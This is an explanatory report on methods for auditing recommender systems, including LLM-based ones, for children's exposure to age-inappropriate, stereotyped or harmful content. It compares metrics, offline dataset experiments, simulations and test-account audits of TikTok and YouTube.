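Warning Amplification is undefined for a user with no R-rated films in their history, because the formula then divides by zero. Leaving these users out would be a serious mistake, because they include the children who have most consistently avoided such films. In the anime data, 174 users under 18 had no items rated R or above in their histories.

Kovacs and colleagues solve the problem by adding one imagined item with the warning to the user's history. If the teenager had watched 20 films and none was R-rated, the baseline would become 1/21:

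WA@25 = 0.44 / (1/21) − 1 = +8.24, or +824%

With 200 films in the history, the same list would score +8,744%. A few such scores could dominate an average. The method also gives a teenager who has never watched an R-rated film the same score as a teenager with one R-rated film in a history of 21.

Audience Label Difference is +44 points however long the history is, so it is a better choice for users with a zero baseline. An auditor who wants to use ratios should report these users separately, giving their number and the share of their recommendations that is unsuitable.

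### Position in the list

People are more likely to notice items near the top of a list, but a plain share counts every position equally. A rank-weighted share gives more weight to the higher positions:

weighted share = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over positions i = 1 to k

Here xᵢ is 1 if the item at position i is unsuitable and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that position. With equal weights, the measure is the share of items that are unsuitable. A common choice of weight is the discount from nDCG, 1/log₂(i + 1), which *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) uses to score the depth of recommended videos. Ghasemian and colleagues reduce the weight by a tenth at each position. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) halves it at each position.

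The choice matters a lot. The table shows the teenager's weighted share when the 11 R-rated films come first among the 25 and when they come last.

| Weight of position i | R-rated films first | R-rated films last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 1/log₂(i + 1) | 59% | 31% |
| 0.9^(i − 1) | 74% | 17% |
| 2^(−i) | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The weights should match how people use the service. Halving the weight at each position makes the first item count for more than all the others combined, which would be hard to justify for a page that displays ten films at once. For a feed that plays one video after another, it is more reasonable to weight items equally up to the point where people usually stop. If the service records which items appeared on the screen, the auditor can count those instead of guessing.

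Some position-based scores measure only the order of a list. Oak and colleagues rescale their halving score so that the best possible order of a given set of items scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A list with one harmful item at the bottom and a list with ten at the bottom therefore both score 1. Ghasemian and colleagues report the probability that a problematic item ranks above an unproblematic one, which also does not measure how many items are problematic. These scores are useful for comparing two orderings of the same items, but not for measuring exposure.

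Oak and colleagues also propose a score that is easier to explain, the fraction of a list a person goes through to reach the first, second or third harmful item. If the teenager's R-rated films come last, the first is at position 15, and the score is 15/25, or 0.60. If they come first, the score is 1/25, or 0.04. The auditor needs a separate rule for lists with no harmful items.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, evaluate recommenders that hold a conversation with the user. They report the plain share of items that violate the user's needs, along with a rank-weighted sum:

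S-DCG@k = Σ xᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

The S-DCG formula does not divide by the total weight, so longer lists can get higher scores. Each violation adds at most 1, so the average S-DCG cannot exceed the average number of violations per list. Yet for the smallest trained model, the paper reports an S-DCG of 0.32 and a violation rate of 0.11% among the top five films, or 0.0055 violations per list. These two figures cannot both follow the stated formulas.

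### Severity

A plain share also gives every R-rated film the same weight, however severe its content. Hao and colleagues use grades from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) for five kinds of content: sex, violence, profanity, drugs and alcohol, and frightening scenes. They then compute a risk between 0 and 1 for a particular sensitivity:

risk = Σ vⱼsⱼ / (3 × Σ vⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the film's grade for content of kind j, and vⱼ is a weight for how much that kind matters for the sensitivity. Suppose that, for someone who avoids gore, violence has a weight of 3, frightening scenes 1, and all other kinds 0. A film with severe violence (grade 3) and moderately frightening scenes (grade 2) then has a risk of (3 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 12, or 0.92. A specific warning that matters to the user, such as the death of an animal, raises the risk to 1 regardless of the grades.

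Hao and colleagues count a film as a violation if its risk is at least 0.66, roughly the "moderate" grade. This brings back part of the original problem, because films at 0.67 and 1 count the same and a film at 0.65 doesn't count at all. An auditor can avoid the threshold by replacing xᵢ in the weighted share with the film's risk. If 8 of the teenager's R-rated films had a risk of 1/3, the other 3 had a risk of 1 and the milder films had a risk of 0, the score with equal weights would be (8/3 + 3) / 25, or about 23%.

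That calculation treats three mild films as equivalent to one severe film, and nothing in the grades justifies this weighting. Publishing the number of films at each grade lets readers choose their own weights.

Severity can also depend on the viewer. The RankAid system in *First, do no harm* multiplies an item's risk by the viewer's vulnerability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An item with a risk of 0.8 counts as 0.72 for someone in a crisis (vulnerability 0.9) but 0.08 for someone who is fairly stable (vulnerability 0.1). An auditor could weight items by this product, but an item harmful to almost anyone would then count for nothing if the viewer's estimated vulnerability were zero.

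### Repetition over a session

A small share of unsuitable videos can still mean many exposures. If the share is 2%, a child who watches 25 videos per session will on average see one unsuitable video every two sessions, while a child who watches 500 will on average see ten per session. An audit of a video feed should therefore report the number of unsuitable videos per session or per hour as well as their share.

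Unsuitable videos may also come in clusters. If 10 of the 100 videos in a session are unsuitable, their share is 10% whether they are spread evenly or appear one after another. The auditor can tell these cases apart by calculating the peak share, which is the highest share in any run of, say, ten consecutive videos. The peak share is 10% when the unsuitable videos are spread evenly and 100% when they appear in a row.

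*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes sequences that end with users viewing large amounts of questionable content that may not explicitly break the platform's rules. This can happen without the user asking for such material, for example because they have joined a group where it is common. Finding these sequences requires data on each user over time.

The auditor should report both the total number of exposures to unsuitable films and the number of distinct films, since a service that repeats a few films has a different problem from one that keeps recommending new ones. If the teenager visits ten times and sees the same 11 R-rated films each time, there are 110 exposures but only 11 distinct films.

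### Averages that hide heavily exposed users

Suppose 100 children each receive 25 recommendations, and 50 of the 2,500 items are unsuitable. Half the children could each receive one unsuitable item, or two children could receive lists containing only unsuitable items.

| | 50 children receive one each | 2 children receive 25 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsuitable share | 2% | 2% |
| Children with at least one unsuitable item | 50% | 2% |
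| Average share for the five most exposed children | 4% | 40% |

The share of users who receive at least one unsuitable item is:

reach@k = (users with at least one unsuitable item in their top k) / (all users)

Reach shows how widespread a problem is. For example, UserKNN recommended at least one item rated R or above to all 174 children who had no such items in their histories. But reach rises with the length of the list, so figures for lists of different lengths are not comparable. If each item independently had a 2% chance of being unsuitable, reach would be 18% for lists of 10, 40% for lists of 25 and 87% for lists of 100.

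The average exposure among the most exposed users shows how severe the problem is for them. Economists call a similar measure conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommender by Singh and colleagues that uses this measure to limit users' cumulative exposure to health risks.

Pooling can hide heavily exposed users too. If one person sees 2 harmful items in 200 recommendations and another sees 10 in 20, the harmful item exposure rate is 12/220, or 5.5%, because it weights every recommendation equally. Averaging the two users' individual shares (1% and 50%) weights each user equally and gives 25.5%.

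Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Morosini and colleagues changed the age, gender or location on accounts that otherwise followed the same instructions. The changes had little effect on average, but they raised or lowered the share of some types of content for some kinds of user. An audit should therefore report results for each age group, even when the overall average shows no problem.

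### Reporting accuracy beside exposure

A recommender can score well on all these measures because it recommends few useful items. Hao and colleagues report that, in a test on video games, one system violated users' needs in only 0.17% of its top-five recommendations, but its recall was just 0.36%. They explain that a system can have a very low violation rate when it recommends games outside the catalogue, because the test cannot count those games as violations.

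Felfernig and colleagues treat accuracy and their other measures as separate objectives. Reporting them separately lets readers choose their own value of λ, the weight given to unsuitable items.

When evaluating recommendations for children, an auditor can also remove unsuitable films from the hidden items before computing nDCG, so that a system earns no credit for recommending them. In the earlier example with two PG-13 and two R-rated hidden films, the system that withheld R-rated films would score 1 instead of 0.64, because it puts both PG-13 films at the top. The unfiltered system would score 0.57 if it ranked the two R-rated films first.

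## Testing recommendation algorithms on public datasets

A researcher can audit recommendation algorithms without access to any platform. As in the hidden-history test, the researcher trains several algorithms on the same users and items from a public dataset and generates a list of recommendations for each user. To audit content, the researcher also attaches labels to the items and counts the labels in the lists separately for each group of users.

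Running several algorithms on the same data helps locate the cause of a problem. If one algorithm recommends far more R-rated films than the rest, that algorithm is probably the cause. If they all recommend about the same number, the cause is more likely to be the catalogue or the users' recorded choices, and switching algorithms won't help much.

### Age ratings in film and anime lists

Ungruh and colleagues compared eight algorithms: a most-popular list, ItemKNN, UserKNN, RP³β, SLIM, a matrix factorisation method, MultiVAE and EASEᴿ. They ran the algorithms on MovieLens-1M and on data from MyAnimeList, a website where fans log and rate the anime they have watched. For the films, they took American age ratings from an online database and settled 75 ambiguous matches by hand. The anime data came with age labels.

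They used only anime that people finished in 2015, the year with the most entries, and only users aged 13 or over. This left 39,377 users, about 1.67 million interactions and 4,805 titles. The users included 6,503 under-18s, from 138 aged 13 to 2,853 aged 17. MovieLens has only 222 under-18s.

Children were not underserved as measured by nDCG. Film recommendations scored highest for users aged 25 to 34, and anime recommendations scored only slightly lower for the youngest fans than for the best-served groups.

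The age ratings gave a different picture. Ungruh and colleagues call an item "high-maturity" if its label is R or above.

| High-maturity share of | Films | Anime |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| All users' interactions | 44.8% | 38.0% |
| Children's histories | 37.8% | 31.0% at age 13, 38.7% at age 17 |
| Children's recommendations | 42–45% | 32–48% |

For films, the high-maturity share of children's lists differed by at most three percentage points across all eight algorithms, including the most-popular list, which is the same for everyone apart from films already seen. The shares were also close to the catalogue's, so random lists would have contained about as many R-rated films. However, they were 4 to 7 points higher than in the children's own histories, which amounts to one to two extra films in a list of 25. The algorithms moved children's lists towards the mix that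 the whole user base watches.

UserKNN, for example, increased the share of R-rated films for users in general, but especially for children, and gave children fewer PG-13 films than they had watched. Children were also the only age group whose recommendations contained a smaller share of PG films than their histories. A likely reason is that most of a child's "neighbours" in this dataset are adults, since adults make up 96% of the users.

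The anime results depended more on the algorithm and the child's age, and the results for younger children were towards the lower end of the range. R was the only label that UserKNN amplified, and it did so to a similar extent at all ages. R-rated anime is more popular than its share of the catalogue would suggest, so an algorithm that follows popular choices will recommend a lot of it. The algorithms rarely recommended the most extreme material. About 30% of SLIM's recommendations were R-rated and another 5 to 10% were for adults only, but fewer than one in a thousand were pornographic, although pornography makes up 5.5% of the catalogue.

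The researchers' rule allows R-rated anime from age 17, so not every high-maturity recommendation was unsuitable. The 17-year-olds make up 44% of the under-18s in the anime data, so the 32–48% range overstates the unsuitable share for children as a whole. The range is accurate for those aged 16 or younger.

### Children with no record of mature anime

The 174 under-18s with no high-maturity anime in their histories are a useful test, because there was no evidence in their data that they wanted such material. On average, 26.41% of the items UserKNN recommended to them were still R-rated, or between six and seven titles in a list of 25. The average for the other under-18s was 34.64%.

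Each of the 174 children received at least one high-maturity title, but 28.5% of the catalogue is in that category, so more than 99.9% of random 25-title lists would also contain one. The average share of R-rated titles in the recommendations is more informative. It is twice their share of the catalogue and almost equal to their share of all interactions, so UserKNN recommended R-rated anime to these children at about the rate that users overall interact with it.

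Some of the children may have watched mature anime before. The experiment counted only titles that a user had finished in 2015 and rated above 6 out of 10, so a teenager who watched an R-rated series in 2014, or hated one in 2015, could be among the 174. Others may have had short histories that contained no R-rated titles by chance. But a real service also has to work from incomplete records, and nothing in these records justified so many R-rated recommendations.

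### Stereotypes in film and book lists

Age ratings don't cover stereotypes, so auditing for stereotypes requires different labels. *Mirror, Mirror* (Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera, 2025) examined top-ten lists from a wide range of algorithms for stereotypes about gender, race and religion. The films came from MovieLens and the books from Goodreads, a website where readers rate and discuss books. Every algorithm frequently recommended items with stereotypes. Gender stereotypes were the most common and appeared in almost every list.

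This does not mean that most of the items were stereotyped. If a quarter of all items contained a gender stereotype and an algorithm picked at random, 94% of its ten-item lists would include at least one. Detection errors also accumulate over a list. A program that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless items would wrongly flag 40% of ten-item lists that contained no stereotypes.

The study grew out of a master's thesis at Delft, *Exploring Children's Exposure to Stereotypes via Recommender Systems* (Al Nahadi, 2023). Al Nahadi used three detection programs, based on machine learning and language models, and found that some content-based and deep-learning algorithms were more likely to recommend stereotyped items. In the later article, however, no algorithm consistently tended to do so.

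Both findings could be correct. An algorithm might recommend many films with gender stereotypes but an ordinary number of such books, or score high for gender and low for religion. It would then stand out in some comparisons without being worse overall. The difference matters to a company choosing an algorithm, because the thesis suggests that avoiding certain types would help, while the article gives little reason to expect that. The article is the better guide, since it is more recent and tests whether a tendency is consistent across comparisons. Its finding also fits the film results, where eight quite different algorithms recommended nearly the same share of R-rated items.

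### Content warnings and an apparently opposite result

Kovacs and colleagues found that personalised methods recommended fewer items with content warnings than simple baselines did. The personalised methods were SVD for films and ALS for fan fiction, both forms of matrix factorisation. A list of "popular" films and random lists of stories amplified these items the most.

The film halves of this study and the age-rating study both use MovieLens data and compare recommendations with what users had liked before, but the studies differ in almost everything else. The share of R-rated films rose in the age-rating study, while the share of films with warnings fell in this one.

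| | Ungruh and colleagues | Kovacs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Age ratings for about 90% of films | Votes on 137 warnings, with no votes for 79% of film-warning pairs |
| Users | Children and adults, reported by age group | 1,000 random users, not separated by age |
| Films | 3,533 | 32,604 |
| Liked films | Rated above 3 out of 5 | The top quarter of each user's ratings |
| "Popular" means | Most interactions | Highest average rating |
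| Personalised algorithms | Seven, tuned for nDCG | One, tuned to predict star ratings |
| List length | 25 | 100 |

The algorithms are probably an important part of the explanation. SVD predicted star ratings fairly well, with a typical error of about 0.76 on a scale from 0.5 to 5, but its top ten rarely included the hidden films. A service whose recommendations missed this often would have few viewers. The amplification scores are based on the top 100 films, but extending the list to 100 added almost none of the hidden films.

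ALS had a similar problem. In a test on a tenth of the stories, its top 100 included only 0.26% of readers' hidden choices, compared with 1.07% for a list of the most popular stories. Kovacs and colleagues used the full dataset to measure amplification. This might have produced a better model, but they don't report its accuracy.

The popular film list is also an odd baseline because it ranks films by average rating, which can put a film with a few high ratings above one that millions have enjoyed. Its top ten contained no more hidden favourites than a random selection did, and its top 50 contained fewer. In the age-rating study, by contrast, the most-popular list contained the films that the most people had liked.

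Missing votes could have lowered the film scores further. A film counts towards a warning's share only if enough visitors have voted "yes", and people have probably voted more on well-known films. Suppose 16% of the films in a user's history and 16% of the recommended films involve a kidnapping. If 60% of the films in the history have votes on kidnapping but only 20% of the recommended ones do, the recorded shares will be 9.6% and 3.2%. Warning Amplification will then be −67%, although the true shares are equal. Missing votes might also explain why random lists had fewer warnings than people's histories. Kovacs and colleagues attribute this difference to the low density of warnings in the catalogue, but the histories come from the same catalogue.

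This difficulty doesn't arise with fan fiction because the warnings come from tags on the stories instead of votes. ALS's low amplification is therefore harder to dismiss as a labelling error, though its accuracy remains a concern.

The cause of the popular film list's high amplification remains unclear. Kovacs and colleagues explain it by saying that many warnings are associated with greater popularity, but their own tests mostly found the opposite. They measured a film's popularity by its average rating, and seven of the ten most common warnings were associated with lower ratings. Films with gore or a kidnapping averaged 0.15 stars less than films without. The other three warnings, for alcohol abuse, hospital scenes and sad endings, were associated with ratings at most 0.06 stars higher. Ranking by average rating should therefore have slightly reduced most of these warnings.

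The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kovacs and colleagues say that personalisation was no worse than simple baselines, and this is nearly true of the film results from Ungruh and colleagues, whose personalised algorithms stayed within three points of the most-popular list. But more than 40% of the films on that list are rated R, so it is a poor recommendation for a child, and matching it does not make an algorithm suitable for children.

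Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by running the eight algorithms on the films with content warnings, leaving out film-warning pairs without votes, and counting R ratings and warnings in the same lists. If warnings still fell while R ratings rose, the labels would explain the disagreement. If both rose, SVD's weak accuracy would be the better explanation.

### Simulating months of use

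All these experiments produce a single list per user, but a person who watches something from the list changes the data used to generate the next one. In a simulation of this cycle, the algorithm recommends a list, a program chooses an item on the user's behalf, and the choice is added to the user's history before the algorithm generates a new list. An auditor can repeat this for hundreds of rounds and measure whether the share of unsuitable items grows.

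Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ARTAI*, describe a prototype for this purpose. Companies built most earlier simulators for their own engineers, whereas ARTAI is for regulators, outside auditors and researchers. It has five parts:

- Analysis tools find patterns in real data, such as how often people watch and what they prefer. The prototype uses MicroLens, a public collection of short videos with titles, comments and viewing records.
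- Classifiers sort the videos or texts by type, including types that are not harmful.
- A generator creates artificial users. An auditor can, for instance, create two groups with the same interests but slightly different histories on one topic.
- A simulator runs the algorithm and chooses items for these users by a stated rule.
- A reporting tool shows which profiles received which kinds of content, and how this changed over time.

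The artificial groups are the most useful feature for a content audit. An auditor could give one group of imaginary 14-year-olds a single extra dieting video and see whether their feeds later diverge from everyone else's. However, Ruan and colleagues present a design but no audit results. An auditor would also need a copy of the algorithm, which platforms don't usually share.

The weak point of any simulation is its rule for how users choose items. Suppose the 14-year-old from the earlier examples has watched 20 films, 6 of them R-rated, and then picks one film from each of 20 new lists. Each list has ten films, and the first four are R-rated.

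| How the simulated teenager chooses | R-rated films among the next 20 | R-rated share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Each film is equally likely | 8 | 35% |
| The chance halves at each position | 19 | 62% |
| Never picks an R-rated film | 0 | 15% |

The lists are identical in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the auditor's assumption about the teenager. In a full simulation, each choice would also affect later lists, which could widen the gap.

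Ungruh, whose doctoral project includes simulations, doubts that existing choice rules suit children. Most simulations apply one rule to every user, and Ungruh reports that these uniform rules failed to reproduce individual behaviour realistically. Children also change as they grow, so a rule that fits a 12-year-old may not fit the same child two years later. This makes simulation least able to predict the long-term effects that make it attractive. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a paper on feedback loops, describes the same trade-off for recommenders in general: simulations can reveal feedback over long periods, but their assumptions may limit how far the results apply outside them.

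A simulation can still be useful if its users don't behave like real children. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) proposes designing artificial users to probe extreme cases, which show the range of behaviour a recommender is capable of. An auditor could simulate one teenager who always picks the most violent film on offer and another who never does. If the second still receives lists of mostly R-rated films after 100 rounds, the algorithm has a problem, however real teenagers choose. This approach can identify an algorithm that ignores a child's consistent refusals, but it can't estimate how many children are affected.

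### Recommenders built on language models

People can now ask a chatbot for a film instead of scrolling through a list. A large language model is trained on text and can recommend titles without a log of the user's viewing. An auditor therefore needs a substitute for the hidden viewing history, and labels for whatever titles the model recommends.

Hao and colleagues, whose graded risk scores appear earlier in this report, ran the best-documented audit of this kind. They used real Reddit conversations in which people asked for films and others made suggestions. A language model read each conversation and assigned the person asking one of 20 sensitivities, such as avoiding gore or needing films safe for children. On 1,212 test conversations, they measured accuracy by the share of the Reddit users' suggestions that a system also named, and safety by the share of its recommendations that conflicted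 with the assigned sensitivity. They identified conflicts using Does the Dog Die? and the parents' guide on the film website IMDb.

| System | Reddit suggestions found in top 10 | Top-5 films that conflict with the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| NBCRS, an older conversational recommender | 7.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4 | 11.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o with collaborative filtering | 12.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 35.1% |
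| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate system, but on average nearly two of its top five films conflicted with the person's sensitivity. It did better than GPT-4 on both measures, so more accurate recommendations aren't always less safe. The smallest model had by far the lowest conflict rate, but it found almost none of the suggested films. As in the test on video games, a low conflict rate can be the result of poor recommendations.

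Hao and colleagues asked people to check 50 of the test cases. The annotators thought the assigned sensitivity fitted the person in 93.3% of cases, which is encouraging given that a model inferred it from a short conversation. Hao and colleagues had already removed Reddit suggestions that conflicted with the sensitivity, but the annotators judged that the remaining ones respected it in only 74% of cases. Hao and colleagues call such conflicts rare, but the annotators found them in about 13 of the 50 cases. If the database missed that many unsuitable films, the true conflict rates may be higher than those in the table.

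The audit covers adults and children together, and its sensitivities are guesses about people unknown to the researchers. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, tested a simpler case in which a language model is told that the user is a teenager. They added this note to 75 ordinary requests for films or television series, such as what to watch at the weekend. They then used another language model to classify each reply as appropriate or inappropriate for ages 13 to 17.

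| Model | Replies judged unsuitable |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80% |
| Gemma-12B | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95% |

These figures are shares of replies, not titles, so they look worse than the others in this section. A reply failed if it included even one title rated R or TV-MA (the television label for mature audiences). If a reply lists ten titles and each has a 9% chance of being unsuitable, 61% of replies will fail. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was also one of the six models tested, and its instructions included no official ratings to check against. Misra and colleagues compared its verdicts on one model's replies with those of two other language models. The three agreed 85.3% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, but models can make the same mistake about a film's rating.

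Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to 43 openly risky questions about subjects such as alcohol and sex, but it failed 80% of the plain film requests. Misra and colleagues then changed one word in each film request, for example asking for an "explicit" film instead of a "good" one. The failure rate fell by 15 to 52 percentage points for five of the models. In the two that the researchers examined more closely, this was mostly because the models refused more often. Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate rose from 33% to 91%. The models seem to have reacted to alarming words more reliably than to the user's age. Telling a recommender that someone is 14 is therefore not enough to make its recommendations suitable, and an audit has to include innocent requests as well as suspicious ones.

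Language models can also rank posts for a social network. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by giving them pools of 100 posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and asking for the best ten. The test was repeated 100 times for each of 54 combinations of model, platform and instruction, producing 5,400 lists. A separate program scored every post for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the pools averaged between 0.08 and 0.19 depending on the platform.

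When told to pick engaging posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose posts whose average toxicity was 0.138 above the pool's. The difference was 0.120 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.028 for GPT-4o Mini. When told to pick informative posts, the three models chose posts whose average toxicity was 0.103, 0.101 and 0.055 below the pool's, respectively. A company could therefore make the same model favour toxic posts or avoid them by changing one sentence of its instructions. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using posts by 1,000 survey respondents, found that models generally favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Neither experiment used personalised lists, so the results can't show what a teenager would receive.

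Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these audits, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. The methods should stay useful for longer because auditors can give each new model the same conversations and requests.

### What public datasets leave out

Experiments on public datasets are easy to repeat, but the data poorly reflect what children watch today. MovieLens-1M contains no film from the past two decades, and the anime experiment used only records from 2015. Neither dataset includes the short videos that make up much of what teenagers now watch, and an algorithm tested on feature films may behave differently on a catalogue that gains millions of clips a day.

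Few users in these datasets are children, and their ages are uncertain. In MovieLens, researchers can't distinguish a 9-year-old from a 17-year-old. Only 12 of the 222 minors had no high-maturity films in their histories, too few for the test done with anime. Users also stated their own ages, and children who gave their real age may be more cautious than those who pretended to be adults. If so, the histories understate how much mature material children watch. Better data are becoming harder to get. Ungruh notes that LFM-2b, a collection of Last.fm listening records with some of the most detailed age information, is no longer publicly available.

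No user saw the lists in these offline experiments, so the researchers could not observe whether a child would skip a film, complain about it, watch it with a parent or be upset by it. The algorithms also ran without the protections that a service might add, such as children's profiles, age limits or a final filter like the one X applies to violent posts. On the other hand, the experiments involved no commercial pressure to keep people watching. The finding that 42 to 45% of children's film recommendations were high-maturity therefore applies to standard algorithms on one old catalogue, and doesn't show what Netflix or TikTok will recommend today.

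## Auditing live platforms with test accounts

A researcher can see what a live platform recommends to teenagers by opening an account with a teenager's date of birth, having a program use it, and recording every item that appears. Researchers call such an account a test account or sock puppet. They need no help from the platform to run one, and it receives recommendations from the real algorithm and catalogue, after whatever safeguards the platform applies. But the program only imitates a teenager, so the results depend on how well the researcher designs the imitation and what they compare it with.

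### Setting up the account

A regulator might ask whether TikTok is safe for 14-year-olds, but that question is too vague to test. An auditor could instead ask whether accounts with a stated age of 14 receive a larger share of weight-loss videos than otherwise identical accounts with a stated age of 21, when both scroll in Germany for an hour a day over ten days. This question specifies the groups, content, measure, place and period before data collection begins.

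Platforms rely heavily on the stated age, which the auditor enters at registration. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that the auditors who checked Meta's compliance with EU rules on advertising to minors used a user's stated age to decide whether Meta knew the user was a minor. But Instagram and TikTok don't accept users under 13, so an auditor imitating an 8-year-old has to convey that age through behaviour.

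A young age can also trigger other settings. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) compared accounts aged 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. YouTube required a parent to supervise the 13-year-olds' accounts, and the researchers chose the least restrictive options to imitate a child with little oversight. Their YouTube results therefore apply to children whose parents choose the same options.

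Auditors also need to control where each account appears to be. Saffari and Pierri found that TikTok's recommendations followed the country of the internet connection rather than the region in the profile, so they routed each account's traffic through the country it was supposed to be in. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), the researchers lost a US-registered account after one day because its connection appeared to come from outside the country. They replaced it and, before every session, checked that each account was still active.

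The script determines what the account does with each video, and auditors' scripts differ widely. Eltaher and colleagues watched every English-language video for about 20 seconds. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, waited 10 to 20 seconds before moving on, while Saffari and Pierri's program moved on after 0.5 to 1 second. An account that treats all videos alike gives the platform almost no information about preferences, so these scripts mostly measure what a platform shows a new user.

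Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, gave each TikTok account one interest, such as beauty or fitness. On the first day, a program searched for related terms, then watched matching videos to the end, liked them and saved them. It stopped after 25 matching videos or after considering 51 candidates. For the next ten days, it did the same with matching videos in the feed and skipped all others. A language model classified each video as matching or not, based on its title and description.

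### Control accounts and repeated runs

A control account follows the same script in the same place at the same time, but differs in the trait under study. Solarova and colleagues ran accounts for minors aged 16 or 17 alongside accounts for adults aged 20 or 21, matched on gender and interest. They avoided the borderline age of 18 but kept the age gap small, so that a difference in what the accounts were shown would be more likely to reflect legal status than generational tastes.

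An auditor can also vary several traits at once. In spring 2023, Hilbert and colleagues created 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Xue and colleagues, who later analysed the videos, describe a design with three kinds of user (an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a struggling 16-year-old), two genders and two races. That makes 12 conditions, with an average of 33 profiles each. Each profile counts in several comparisons, so the same 396 profiles can test the effect of gender, race, age and apparent distress. But the design had no adult profiles, so it couldn't test whether the platforms protected minors more than adults.

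Two accounts with identical settings can receive different feeds by chance, so an auditor needs several accounts in each condition. The auditor also has to prevent one run from affecting the next. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used a fresh browser session for every run.

### Recording and comparing what appears

The program should record every item the platform shows, including items the program skips. One auditing tool, described in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), saves the whole response that the platform sends to the browser. The program should also record search results, because a child can see an upsetting image without opening a video. Xue and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Radesky and colleagues found that children who searched YouTube for popular videos often saw harmful material in the list of results,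 such as disturbing or violent thumbnails.

Auditors should also save the videos quickly. When Xue and colleagues downloaded the short videos from the 2023 experiment that October, five to six months after collection, about 4% were no longer available (11% on Instagram). Moderators had probably removed some of them, in which case the remaining videos would make the feeds look milder than they were.

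People who label the videos should not know which account received them. In the audit by Eltaher and colleagues, the labellers also managed the accounts, so they may have known the stated ages. A second person reviewed a video only if the first had marked it as harmful. If the first labeller was stricter with the 13-year-olds' feeds, the comparison between ages would be biased.

The auditor then has to choose between reporting the share of videos that contain something and the total number seen, and the choice can reverse the result. In the test of beauty fans by Solarova and colleagues, 26% of the minor's videos and 23% of the adult's contained some form of advertising. But the adult's videos were shorter, so the adult saw 1,088 videos in ten hours and the minor saw 651. The adult therefore saw about 25 videos with advertising per hour, and the minor about 17.

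### What a comparison by age can show about cause

The basic calculation is a difference between two averages:

effect of stated age = (average harmful share across minors' accounts) − (average harmful share across adults' accounts)

If the test accounts differ only in stated age, any difference in their recommendations that is too large to be chance must come from how the platform responds to that age. Comparing real 13-year-olds with real 40-year-olds can't establish this, because the two groups also watch different things.

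A platform may respond to an account's stated age by filtering some videos for minors, switching on different default settings, or recommending what other people of that stated age have watched. Suppose test accounts with a stated age of 13 receive more videos of dangerous pranks. The filter might be failing, or the algorithm might have learned that 13-year-olds like pranks. An outside audit can attribute the difference to stated age, but it can't show which explanation is correct.

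Scripts that react to the videos they are shown can also amplify early differences between accounts. If the minor's first ten videos include two about dieting and the adult's include one, a script that likes dieting videos will widen the gap. The final difference includes this feedback, which is appropriate for measuring what might happen over a week. But an auditor who wants to isolate the platform's initial response to age should have both accounts treat every video the same way.

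Finding no difference between accounts is also hard to interpret. Saffari and Pierri split harmful videos into those TikTok bans for everyone and those it allows for adults but restricts for minors. When Swedish accounts scrolled without searching, restricted material made up 8.6% of videos for accounts set to age 13 and 24.5% for those set to age 40, as working age limits would produce. Yet banned material made up 15.1% of the feeds of the Swedish 13-year-old accounts, the highest share in the audit. Neither result would be visible in the overall share of harmful videos. The split is rough because the model that labelled the videos often disagreed with people about the type of harm.

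### Minors' feeds compared with adults'

Three audits compared the share of videos that were harmful on 13-year-olds' accounts and on young adults' accounts. The young adults were 18 in the audit by Eltaher and colleagues, slightly older than 18 in the one by Xue, Corso and colleagues, and 19 in the rows from Saffari and Pierri.

| Audit | Setting | Age 13 | Young adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues | YouTube, scrolling only | 15% | 8.2% |
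| Eltaher and colleagues | YouTube, with searches | 8% | 8.3% |
| Eltaher and colleagues | TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Eltaher and colleagues | TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Xue, Corso and colleagues | TikTok in Italy (median account) | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok in France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok in Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok in Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

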